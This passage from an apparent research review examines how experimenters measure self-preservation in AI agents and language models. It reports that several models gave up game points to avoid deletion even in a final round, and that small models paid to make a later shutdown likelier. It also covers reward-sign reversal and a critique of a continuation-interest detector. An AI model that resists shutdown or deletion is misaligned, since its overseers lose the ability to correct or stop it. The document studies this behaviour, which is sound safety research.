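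Changing the pain scale also changed the results. GPT-4o had a clear threshold when pain intensity was given in numbers but not when it was described in words. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to taking them when the pain was "excruciating", probably because it ranked the two descriptions in the wrong order. Before interpreting how much a model will accept to stop or give up to continue, an experimenter should check that it ranks the offers and penalties as intended.

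Payments can also arouse suspicion. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six language models between €0.10 and €1,000 for putting up with inconveniences such as a longer wait for food delivery. It defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment a model accepts with probability 0.5, which is the same idea as the indifference price. In at least one scenario, every model became much less willing to take money when the inconvenience was zero. When asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. A model that turns down a payment for shutdown may also be suspicious of the offer, so testers should also offer it the same amounts for doing something harmless.

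### Points for accepting shutdown or deletion

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) kept the rules of this game but replaced the pain with events that could happen to a language model. In one version, picking 3 would shut down all the infrastructure running the model, for a time rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). In another, picking 3 would create a chance that someone would delete the model's weights, rated from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certainty). The researchers collected 50 answers at each level from eight models. They did not train the models, and each answer came from a fresh conversation.

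The table gives the levels at which five of the models switched from taking the third point to giving it up, according to the fitted curves. The last column comes from a variant that added a sentence saying this was the final round of the game.

| Model | Length of shutdown (0–10) | Chance of deletion | Chance of deletion, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.0 | 45% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Same answer at every level | 5% | 5% |
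| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | Above 10 | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Below 0 | 39% | 26% |

The deletion results give an estimate, in points, of how much a model values continuing. Suppose a model expects to earn V more points in later rounds if it survives. If picking 3 carries a chance p of deletion, it is worth 3 + (1 − p)V, while picking 2 is worth 2 + V. The two choices are equal when pV = 1, so a model that switches at 45 percent acts as if it had about 2.2 points to lose, or roughly one more round. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 when there was no chance of deletion but 2 when the chance was 10 percent, the lowest nonzero risk tested, so it acted as if it had more than 10 points to lose.

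However, the prompt did not mention later rounds, so these values of V could reflect either rounds the models assumed would follow or something other than points. The final-round variant helps tell these apart, because a model that weighs only points in the game has no later points to lose and should pick 3 even if deletion is certain.

None of the five models did this. GPT-5 moved in the expected direction and accepted a much higher chance of deletion than before, but it still tended to refuse at the highest levels. The other four switched at the same risk as before or a lower one. These changes are uncertain because the researchers collected only ten answers per level in this variant, but the refusals are hard to reconcile with a model that weighs only points.

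Mikaelson and colleagues find partial support for the instrumental explanation in another of GPT-5's responses, its tendency to give up points to avoid losing capabilities. This tendency was statistically significant in the original game but not in the final round. However, the slope of the fitted curve changed only from −0.20 to −0.16. The final round had a fifth as many answers, so the loss of significance may reflect only the smaller sample.

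The refusals in the final round fit an intrinsic motive, but they have at least two other explanations. A model may have goals outside the game, such as helping later users, that deletion would also prevent it from pursuing, which would make the refusals instrumental self-preservation with a different goal. The model may also have learned in training to avoid options that mention deletion, regardless of the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues consider safety training a possible cause.

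GPT-4o's response to shutdown looks like learned avoidance of this kind. Its switching point was below zero, meaning it usually gave up the third point even when the shutdown lasted no time and there was nothing to avoid except the description.

Some models also gave up points to avoid events that would not shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5's threshold for giving up the point was level 1.4 for reduced computing power, 3.0 for shutdown and 3.8 for human oversight. The scales measure different things, so these numbers don't show which event the model avoided most. But they suggest that it avoids shutdown partly because it avoids any drawback attached to an option.

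In both this game and Keeling and colleagues' version, the extra payment was always a single point. The results are therefore like a price measured at only one value of r, which cannot separate a bonus for continuing from a high estimate of future reward. A fuller test would state how many rounds remain and how many points each one pays, then vary the payment for accepting deletion. If ten rounds of 3 points remained, a model that weighs only points should require at least 30 points to accept deletion. With no rounds left, it should accept any payment. If its minimum stayed at 20 even then, the test would show that something other than points affected its choice, but not whether this was a preference for continuing as such, a goal outside the game or a reaction to the word "deletion".

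### Paying for a later shutdown

In the experiments so far, the subject gives something up to avoid an immediate harm. Cullen and colleagues, whose gridworld agents could press buttons to postpone shutdown, also let language models pay for a later shutdown. The June 2026 version of their paper reports results for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

One of the prompts asks for a speech for a mayor, which will receive a score from 0 to 10. Shutdown will come either after 60,000 time steps, which allows a speech worth 4 points, or after 110,000, which allows one worth 9. The model can spend some of its effort on changing the odds:

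| | Shutdown at 60,000 steps | Shutdown at 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

The model can give up 1 point to make the longer run more likely, and it loses that point no matter when shutdown comes. The test had 500 prompts of this form. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of sampling written answers.

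They ran the test before and after training the models to be neutral about when shutdown comes. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered a shorter and a longer run, both with a better and a worse result. Training rewarded the model for varying its choice of length while always picking the better result. The prompts gave each option a definite length and involved no odds, so the models had not practiced turning down an offer to change the odds.

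| | Qwen, original | Qwen, trained | Llama, original | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Qwen's average fell past 0.5, and Llama's moved further away from it. If the training had made the models choose at random, both averages would have moved toward 0.5. The models' neutrality about the length of a run had carried over to a situation where they could pay to change it.

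An earlier version of the experiment used a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a different task. The model read written descriptions of gridworlds in which it could influence a human overseer and so make a longer run more likely. Training cut the rate of influencing the overseer from 91 to 47 percent. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because both the model and the task changed.

Cullen and colleagues also used three control sets of 200 prompts each, to check that the trained models were not simply rejecting every offer to change the odds:

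| Control | Effect of changing the odds | Trained Qwen | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Better score at each length, and a higher expected score | Favored it | Reluctant |
| Zero cost | Same score at each length | Nearly indifferent | Reluctant |
| Joint no-shift | Worse score at each length, and a lower expected score | Weakly rejected it | Similar to Qwen |

Qwen's choices followed the cost, as a neutral agent's would. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when that would have improved its work at either length. It had apparently learned, at least in part, to avoid the option itself. This is learned avoidance in the opposite direction, since Llama avoided interfering with shutdown. The low figure in the main test would not have revealed it.

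### When buying time lowers the score

The original models' willingness to pay is weak evidence of self-preservation. In all 500 prompts of the main test, paying raised the expected score, so a model that only maximized its score would have paid every time. Qwen's average was only 0.62, but when it chose between runs of definite length, it picked the longer one with probability 0.995. It may not always have paid because it weighed the odds poorly or because it tended to avoid a lower score at each length.

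A higher fee would make the test more informative. In the speech example, changing the odds without any fee would raise the expected score from 6 to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5. A fee of c points lowers this to 7.5 − c, so a score-maximizer should pay at most 1.5 points. At a fee of 2 points, paying lowers the expected score from 6 to 5.5. A model that still pays is giving up score for a later shutdown, as an agent with intrinsic self-preservation would.

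Varying the fee would show the most the model will pay, and any amount above 1.5 points would measure how much it values the extra time itself. A model that stops paying at 2 points values the time at half a point. It gets 15,000 extra steps on average, because paying adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a run that is 50,000 steps longer.

A model might overpay out of caution rather than intrinsic self-preservation, because changing the odds also halves the risk of a short run and a poor speech. Giving both lengths the same score would remove this motive. If the speech is worth 6 points whenever shutdown comes, extra time adds no points, and a score-maximizer should refuse even the smallest fee. This test resembles the endless room without reward, except that the model has to pay to stay longer.

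Two more comparisons would help rule out mistakes by the model. The same prompts could describe a human contractor whose deadline might move. A model that overpaid there too would probably be miscalculating the odds. Other prompts could offer an earlier shutdown for the same fee. A model that paid for both earlier and later shutdowns would be responding to the offer of an action. If it paid only for a later one, its behavior would be harder to explain without some form of self-preservation.

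The joint no-shift control already includes prompts in which buying time lowers the expected score. Cullen and colleagues discuss its results only for the trained models, where a low rate of buying time on these prompts shows that the training worked. Looking for self-preservation would require the rate for the original models, before they were trained to be neutral.

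## Reversing the sign of reward

Reversing the sign of an agent's reward lowers the value of continuing all at once, whereas a per-step penalty lowers it gradually. After a reversal, an agent that keeps going only for the reward should try to end the episode. There is more evidence on reversal than on per-step penalties because engineers have often changed reward signs for other reasons, but nearly all of it comes from agents trained from scratch under the new sign.

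"Reversal" can mean two different changes. Subtracting a constant from every reward can make positive rewards negative without changing how the outcomes rank. Multiplying every reward by −1 also reverses the ranking, so the best outcome becomes the worst.

### When death is worth zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* how the first change affects an ideal agent called AIμ. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the action with the highest value. It dies when the environment sends it no further observation or reward, so it takes no further action.

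In the mathematical model, the probabilities of the agent's next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall represents the chance of death. If they add up to 0.7 after some action, that action carries a 30 percent chance of death.

Their first result is that death, defined this way, is equivalent to a state that the agent can never leave and that pays 0 forever. The value of a policy is a sum over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Adding the new state does not change the probabilities or rewards of the futures in which the agent survives. The futures that enter the new state make up the missing 30 percent, but every step spent there adds 0. The sum is the same as before for any policy, so the agent makes the same choices. (The comparison between termination and an endless room without reward relies on the same equality.)

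Two short proofs follow. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0.

- If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death. Certain death is worth 0. The action with a nonzero value must be worth more than 0, since no negative reward could pull it below, so the agent prefers it.
- If every reward is negative, the agent seeks certain death whenever it can. Every other action leads to at least some negative reward and is worth less than 0, so death is the best choice.

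Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can enter room A and stay, enter room B and stay, or die. The table shows what happens when a designer subtracts 1 from every reward the agent can receive while alive.

| Choice | Original reward per step | Original value | Value after subtracting 1 | Value if death also loses 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.8 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Room B | 0.3 | 3 | −7 | −7 |
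| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Room A stays better than room B by 5 throughout. Death moves from last place to first, although nothing about death has changed. In the last column, the designer represents death as a state and lowers its reward too, so every value falls by 10 and the original order returns. The shift therefore changes the order only when the reward for death stays at 0 while the others fall.

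The proofs do not cover rewards of both signs, but the same comparison with 0 applies. Subtracting 0.5 instead of 1 would make room A worth 3 and room B worth −2. The agent would enter room A if it could but would prefer death to room B.

AIμ is a purely instrumental agent because reward is its only motive, so its response to the shift follows from its definition. Martin and colleagues describe the range of rewards as a setting for the strength of self-preservation. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. They also warn that the ideal agents in their paper cannot be computed and that real agents may behave differently.

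### An agent that has never died

AIμ knows which actions are fatal, but an agent that has to learn this from a single life would not survive the most informative observation, which is the result of taking a fatal action.

Martin and colleagues study this problem in AIXI, an idealized agent that starts with many hypotheses about its environment and updates their probabilities as it goes. Suppose each step carries a 10 percent risk of death, and the agent initially considers that hypothesis and one with no risk equally likely. Surviving a step is slightly more likely if there is no risk, so after 20 steps the odds in favor of the risky hypothesis have fallen from 1 to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The agent now estimates the risk of the next step at about 1 percent. Martin and colleagues prove that on the path AIXI actually takes, its estimated risk of death goes to 0 with probability 1, even when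 the true risk does not.

The estimate can stay high for actions the agent has never taken. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that always takes the safe action learns nothing about the cliff, so it can keep believing that jumping would kill it.

A reversal test requires the agent to know which actions end the episode. An agent that doesn't know this has no reason to choose those actions when rewards turn negative, and its failure to seek termination would look like a motive to continue. Game-playing agents are less prone to this problem because they usually train over thousands of episodes and encounter many endings.

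### Removing the end from the agent's accounts

Ordinary training software also counts the end of an episode as worth 0. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) describes the consequences for Atari games. An agent that receives +1 for every step alive and 0 on death can score highly in some games without seeing the score. One is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks and loses a life by missing it. If the rewards are negative instead, the agent tries to end the game as quickly as possible.

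"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" studies agents that receive reward only for curiosity, measured as the error in the agent's prediction of what comes next. This reward is never negative, so ending it at death would have encouraged survival whether or not the agent was curious about anything. The researchers therefore removed the signal that marks the end of a game. The agent's value estimates then continued through death into the next game, so the value of dying depended on the reward the next game was likely to bring.

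The agents still avoided dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, death replaced a complicated pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar full wall.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for encountering things it cannot predict, and its rewards continue in a new game after it dies. Subtracting a constant from every reward should not affect its behavior, because the next game would carry the same deduction. Multiplying the rewards by −1 probably would, because the agent would then do best where it could predict everything, and dying would be a quick way to get there. Under the original rewards, such agents appear to avoid termination, but they are avoiding a predictable place where they would earn little reward.

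### Imitators that would not finish

The effect of the sign is clearest in a method called adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert rather than from the agent. The agent receives more reward the more its moves look like the expert's. Two formulas for this reward are common:

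positive form: −log(1 − D)

negative form: log D

Both formulas rise with D, so they rank moves in the same order, but the positive form is never below 0 and the negative form is never above it. If the discriminator is undecided, D is 0.5, and each step gives a reward of +0.69 under one formula and −0.69 under the other. The end of the episode gives a reward of 0 under both. Switching formulas therefore has much the same effect as the shift that Martin and colleagues analyzed.

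*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how the positive form can reward an agent for not finishing. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the agent goes back to state 1 once before finishing. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route totals about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44, so the agent gets more of the learned reward by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

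Another experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. An untrained discriminator that always gave 0.5 replaced the trained one, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and no information from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's recordings directly. It could only have learned to stay upright because falling stopped the reward.

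Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compared the formulas in five gridworlds. Two of the worlds end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure:

- in "four doors", opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success;
- in "two doors", the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode;
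- in "lava room", touching lava ends the episode.

They trained new agents with each reward formula, keeping the worlds and the 1,000 expert runs the same. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agents succeeded. The last two rows show attempts to remove the bias.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Four doors | Two doors | Lava room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive form | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
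| Negative form | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Both signs: log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Under the positive form, episodes ran to the time limit in all five worlds. These agents avoided the goal itself, although reaching it was harmless and was what the expert always did. Jena and colleagues explain this with a simplified discriminator that pays R for an expert move and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong move and a right one earns

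γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. At 0.99, it is about 50 times as much.

The constant penalty had the opposite effect. In the empty room, it brought every run to the goal, even though the agents had no information from the expert. In the four-door world, the agents went to the nearest door, whatever its color.

### Giving the end a reward of its own

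Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by having the discriminator score the end of an episode like any other state, instead of fixing its reward at 0. To do this, they added an input that marks whether the episode is over and treated the finished state as one that continues forever. Being finished gets a high reward if the expert usually finishes early, because it then looks like expert behavior, and a low reward if the expert stays upright and only the agent falls.

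The uninformative discriminator shows why this works. Under the positive form with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that continues forever at 0.69 per step receives a discounted total of 69. It receives the same total if it finishes now and collects 0.69 per step in the finished state, so it no longer has a reason to prolong the episode or cut it short.

The test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, the positive form of the reward failed completely without a learned reward for the end of an episode. When that learned reward was included, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

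However, the correction does not distinguish between different endings because, as Jena and colleagues point out, a finished state looks the same however the agent reached it. In their four-door world, agents trained with their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm, opened the red door only 26 percent of the time, about as often as chance. Their alternative, in the last row of the table, allows rewards of both signs and gives a reward of 0 when D is 0.5, the same as at the end. It did at least as well as every other formula in all five worlds.

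Kostrikov and colleagues had found a drawback in that formula too. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. This matters most in tasks like Hopper, where ending early is a failure.

Engineers still choose the reward's sign to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the same failure to finish in tasks where success ends the episode, and a remedy of subtracting the maximum possible reward so that every reward is negative.

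These experiments confirm that the sign of the reward can determine whether an agent seeks or avoids the end. They do not show which kind of avoidance an agent has, because each agent trained under its own reward formula. They do limit one kind of intrinsic motive. If the training method itself added a bonus for continuing, that bonus must have been smaller than 0.69 per step in the empty room, since every agent there left.

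### Training on the wrong reward

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) report results that seem to contradict all of this. They trained agents on a negated reward that punished staying upright, and many stayed upright anyway.

These agents, by contrast, learned offline from a fixed set of recordings and could not try actions themselves. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those they used to tune the algorithms. They kept the recorded movements and changed only the reward attached to each one. Agents trained on either the true rewards, all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

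They compared five algorithms:

- ATAC and PSPI judge a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its value, chosen from those that fit the recordings.
- CQL lowers the values of actions that the recordings do not support.
- IQL has no explicit penalty of this kind but keeps close to the recorded behavior.
- Decision Transformer predicts which action would follow in a recording with a given total reward, and does not maximize reward at all.

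The tasks included 15 in which a robot arm handles objects and three in which a simulated body moves forward. The three bodies are hopper, which has one leg, walker2d, which has two, and halfcheetah. An episode ends early if hopper or walker2d falls, but halfcheetah's episodes always run to full length. Each of the three bodies came with five sets of recordings, made by controllers of different skill.

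In hopper, each upright step gives a true reward of 1 plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. After negation, standing still gives a reward of about -1 per step, and moving forward gives even less. An agent that had learned that a fall ends these losses should fall at once. The table shows how many steps the agents trained on negated reward lasted on average, out of a maximum of 1,000.

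| Source of the recordings | Recordings themselves | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random controller | 22 | 959 | 749 | 12 | 6 | 295 |
| Medium controller | 457 | 998 | 908 | 631 | 962 | 633 |
| Mixed controllers ("medium-replay") | 197 | 910 | 1,000 | 88 | 154 | 826 |
| Medium and expert controllers | 622 | 998 | 989 | 883 | 902 | 852 |
| Expert controller | 973 | 999 | 996 | 440 | 603 | 979 |

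ATAC stayed up for at least 910 steps on average with every set of recordings. In the first set, the recorded hopper usually fell after about 22 steps.

The next table shows scores measured by the true reward, scaled so that a random controller scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each cell has two scores, the first after training on the true reward and the second after training on the negated reward.

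| Algorithm | Hopper, medium | Walker2d, medium | Halfcheetah, medium and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 → 91.5 | 86.8 → 72.7 | 91.5 → 41.0 |
| PSPI | 94.5 → 89.4 | 87.7 → 77.5 | 86.7 → 42.2 |
| IQL | 57.4 → 63.0 | 78.4 → 53.3 | 94.8 → 37.9 |
| CQL | 85.0 → 89.0 | 81.4 → 14.5 | 75.2 → 42.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.4 → 62.6 | 76.6 → 75.5 | 78.8 → 78.3 |
| Recordings themselves | 44.3 | 62.0 | 64.4 |

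In hopper, four of the five algorithms scored slightly higher on the true reward when they trained on its negative. In halfcheetah, four of the five lost about half their score or more.

### Why the hopper stayed up

Li and colleagues trace the effect to two causes. The first is pessimism, a standard precaution in offline learning. An agent that learns by trying things will soon discover if it has overrated an unfamiliar action, but an offline agent can't, because it learns only from recordings. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimistic algorithms therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate. In a common version, the penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is how often the action appears in the recordings, so an action that appears once gets ten times the penalty of one that appears 100 times. *Offline Reinforcement Learning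 in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the result as staying within the distribution of the data.

For the hopper, falling is therefore not worth 0, because it leads to states that the recordings do not cover and that the agent treats as bad. In ATAC and PSPI, the lowest value allowed as a training target was at least twice as negative as the value of receiving the worst recorded reward forever. If the worst reward were −3 and the discount factor 0.99, staying upright at −3 per step would be worth −300, but an unfamiliar state could be worth as little as −600.

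The second cause is a pattern in the recordings that Li and colleagues call length bias. A recording stops when the hopper falls, so longer recordings show better movement. In the medium hopper set, the score is almost proportional to the length. To stay among recorded states for a long time, an agent has to move like the hopper in the longest recordings, whatever reward is attached to them.

Their theory combines the two causes. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the reward it was given among policies that stay within the recordings. If all such policies are good, the reward hardly matters.

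In halfcheetah, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so length gives no information about quality. The set in the table contains both slow and fast runs, and an agent can stay within the recordings by copying either. The reward therefore determines which runs the agent copies, and the negated reward favors the slow ones. Expert recordings leave the agent less choice, and ATAC trained only on those scored 94.0 with the true reward and 93.1 with the negated one.

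The negated reward affected the agents' behavior. On the walker2d recordings from medium and expert controllers, ATAC scored 96.8 when every reward was 0 and 72.7 when the reward was negated. With the negated reward, it lasted the full 1,000 steps in every test. It probably chose the slower of the recorded gaits, which the negated reward favored, but did not choose to fall.

### The falls that were missing from the recordings

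When Li and colleagues used a wrong reward for hopper or walker2d, they first removed the terminal transitions, the steps in which the body falls and the episode ends. This changes what we can conclude about termination from these results.

They explain that a terminal transition acts like a recorded state where the agent can stay forever. If the falls had remained in the recordings, an agent could have stayed within the recordings by falling. The falls were also removed because these recordings contain only a placeholder for the state after a fall.

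The agents therefore had no evidence that falling would end the punishment, so an agent that stayed upright was not rejecting a known way to end it. In terms of Martin and colleagues' result, an unknown region with a very low estimated value had replaced the option worth 0.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing the falls only with the true reward. They describe the results for ATAC and PSPI as similar with and without the falls, and the scores mostly support this. An exception is the hopper data recorded from a random controller, where ATAC lasted 79 steps with the falls included and 567 without them. Removing the falls can therefore greatly prolong an episode even when the sign of the reward stays the same.

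Some of the short episodes probably occurred because the agents had failed to learn to stand, not because they were seeking termination. CQL lasted only 6 steps and IQL only 12 after training on negated reward from those recordings. In the same check, with the true reward and with the falls removed, they still lasted only 17 and 15 steps.

The missing condition is a negated reward with the falls left in the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing upright forever would be worth about −100 or less, while falling soon would lose only a few points. Almost every recording from the random controller ends in a fall, so the data would cover falls well and pessimism would barely lower their estimated value. A pessimistic agent would probably fall over quickly.

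### What "survival instinct" refers to

Li and colleagues use "survival instinct" to mean an incentive to stay within the recorded data over the long term. Their experiments with the robot arm show that this incentive can lead an agent to end an episode, although the phrase suggests a motive to keep existing.

In those tasks, reaching the goal ended the episode, and this time the training data included the terminal transitions. Unsuccessful recordings stopped after 500 steps. The true reward was between −1 and 0 per step, so the negated reward was between 0 and 1. An agent that maximized the negated reward should have avoided the goal, as the imitators with a positive reward did. Instead, ATAC and PSPI usually reached the goal about as often as an agent that copied the recordings directly, or more often. For example, ATAC inserted a peg into a hole in 92 percent of tests with the negated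 reward and 82 percent with the true reward, compared with 58 percent for direct copying.

The coverage of the recordings again explains the result. A finished task counts as a state the agent can stay in forever, while an unfinished one leads after 500 steps to states the recordings don't cover, so the agent has to finish the task to stay within the data. The same incentive that kept the hopper's episodes going therefore led the arm to end its episodes.

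This pessimism is not intrinsic self-preservation, since an agent with that motive would value continuing in both cases. It is not instrumental self-preservation either, because the hopper had nothing to gain from the steps it preserved. It is closer to learned avoidance, since both consist of low values set during training, but pessimism assigns those values to situations missing from the agent's data rather than to ones the agent has met.

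It is uncertain whether most of these pessimistic agents would avoid an unfamiliar off switch, or any other unfamiliar object. Pessimism shapes their values during training, and a finished network may respond unpredictably to an object that was not in its recordings.

Li and colleagues' tuning of the algorithms may also have strengthened the effect. For each wrong reward, they tried up to four settings, most of which changed the degree of pessimism, and kept the one that scored best by the true reward. They then trained new agents with that setting. In hopper, the true reward includes a point for every upright step, so this procedure favored settings that kept the hopper upright. The tuning did not affect Decision Transformer, which they did not tune.

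### Retraining under a new sign

Li and colleagues trained a separate agent for each reward, as did Jena and colleagues, so neither experiment is a transfer test. This matters because even an agent that only stores values will seek an ending after it is retrained under a negative reward. The same agent would still avoid that ending if it were tested without retraining.

In offline retraining, the new agent also learns from behavior that the old reward may have produced. The expert hopper recordings, for example, come from a controller that learned to stay upright for reward. An agent that copies them after the reward is negated will stay upright too, even if it has learned nothing about why the controller did so.

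A brief search found no study from 2024 to 2026 that repeated the experiment with negated reward or ran it with the falls left in. A later paper, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), is relevant to the claim that varied recordings make the reward more important. It trained offline agents on scheduling problems and found that recordings of random solutions could be better training data than narrower sets of good ones. This advantage shrank or reversed when the recordings were incomplete or the reward did not match the goal. Scheduling involves no choice about whether to be shut down, but the result fits the halfcheetah scores, which came from agents that had several recorded behaviors to choose from and needed the right reward to choose well.

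A planner with a learned model would allow a proper reversal test on the hopper. Li and colleagues' theory covers some algorithms that learn a model, but they did not include any in their experiments. The experimenter could train one model on recordings that include falls and another on recordings without them, then freeze both. The planner would compute its choices afresh from the current reward, with no stored values left over from training. The experimenter could also switch the penalty for unfamiliar states on or off. After the reward is negated, the planners should behave as follows if they pursue only reward:

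| Recordings used for the model | No penalty for unfamiliar states | Penalty for unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| Falls included | Falls | Falls |
| Falls removed | Depends on what the model predicts after a fall | Stays upright |

Only the lower right cell resembles the conditions in which Li and colleagues' hoppers stayed upright. A planner that stayed upright in the top row would be harder to explain. The experimenter would first have to check that the planner's model predicts that a fall ends the episode, and that the planner looks far enough ahead for the losses from standing to exceed the loss from falling.

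## A detector built on the claim that behavior cannot tell the difference

Payment and reversal tests change what an agent gains from continuing in order to separate its possible motives. Altman argues that monitoring behavior cannot reliably distinguish intrinsic agents from instrumental ones. His Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol instead fits a statistical model to recordings of agents and checks that model for a signature of the motive.

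Altman uses "Type A" for the purely intrinsic agent, which maximizes its time alive, and "Type B" for the purely instrumental agent, which maximizes reward. Both move on a 10-by-10 board with a goal cell and a shutdown trap. Each recording covers 100 steps and stores seven numbers per step: two coordinates, the action, the reward, a safety signal, the distance to the goal, and whether the agent is alive. Altman built in each agent's objective, so the correct label for every recording is known.

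### How the detector scores a recording

The model is a Boltzmann machine, a network that learns which combinations of inputs tend to occur together. It has eight hidden units, which act like switches that the inputs push up or down. Altman uses a version with mathematics borrowed from quantum physics, although it runs on an ordinary computer. For each step of a recording, the model produces a density matrix, a table that describes the joint state of the hidden units. The detector takes the part that describes four of the eight units, written ρ_A, and computes its von Neumann entropy:

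S = −Tr(ρ_A log ρ_A) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The pᵢ are the eigenvalues of ρ_A. They behave like probabilities and add up to 1. The entropy is 0 when the four units are in one definite state and rises as more states become likely.

Altman's hypothesis is that a motive to continue for its own sake ties the two halves of the hidden layer closely together, and that higher entropy reflects this coupling. The formula for the density matrix does not support that interpretation. It starts from an energy function

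H = −Σ aⱼhⱼ − Γ Σ σⱼˣ

where hⱼ is the state of hidden unit j, aⱼ is the push it gets from the inputs, and the second term, with strength Γ, mixes its up and down states. Every term concerns a single unit, and none links one unit to another. For any given input, the density matrix is therefore a product of eight independent parts, and S is the sum of four separate entropies. With Altman's settings, a unit contributes about 0.58 if the inputs do not push it either way, and less the harder they push. The score can't exceed about 2.33, and a high score means that the four units are undecided, whether or not they have anything to do with the other four.

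The score could still separate the two types of agent, because different recordings push the units differently.

### Results on the board

The main evaluation used 30 recordings per class from the same kind of board used to fit the model, so it did not test transfer. To count as Type A, a recording had to score above 1.97 on entropy and pass three other thresholds. Two filters also removed repetitive behavior. Altman reports 100 percent accuracy, with average entropy 0.381 higher for Type A than for Type B.

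The size of this gap varies considerably between runs on boards of the same size:

| Run | Entropy gap |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.381 |
| Rerun for a significance test | 0.577 |
| Comparison with other models, 100 recordings per class | 0.241 |
| Test of different numbers of hidden units, with eight units | 0.038 |
| Test of different board sizes, with a 10-by-10 board | 0.863 |

The gap is positive every time, but the fourth figure falls below the 0.05 that Altman requires for a pass. He points to differences in sample size and length of training. On a 50-by-50 board, the gap shrinks to 0.0025.

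Altman also concludes that only the quantum version of the model separates the two types, but one of his results contradicts this. AUC, a standard measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen Type A recording scores higher than a randomly chosen Type B recording. The quantum version has an AUC of 1.0. An ordinary Boltzmann machine has an AUC of 0.000 and an accuracy of 50 percent, which Altman counts as a failure. But an AUC of 0.000 means that every Type A recording scored below every Type B recording, so labeling the low scores Type A would have sorted them perfectly. The other models did separate the types poorly. *Persistence Signal Detector (UCIP)*, Altman's documentation for the code, reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.65 for three of them.

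In another experiment, Altman varied the weight that an agent placed on continuing from 0 to 1 in 11 steps, with 20 recordings at each. The average entropy at each step had a correlation of 0.934 with the weight, but individual recordings overlapped heavily. The average rose from 0.60 to 0.84, while the standard deviation was 0.25 at weight 0 and 0.37 at weight 1. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a recording from an agent with full weight on continuing would outscore one from an agent with no weight on it only about 70 percent of the time. All the averages were also far below the 1.97 threshold from the main evaluation, so an entropy score means little without recordings of known agents to compare it with.

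The detector often raised false alarms on agents designed to confuse it. It labeled 40 percent of high-entropy controls as Type A. For agents that imitated Type A to varying degrees, the false alarm rate ranged from 40 to 75 percent, with no steady trend as the imitation increased. Altman's limit for practical use was 25 percent. But the filters rejected agents that moved in cycles.

### The corridor and the shutdown tests

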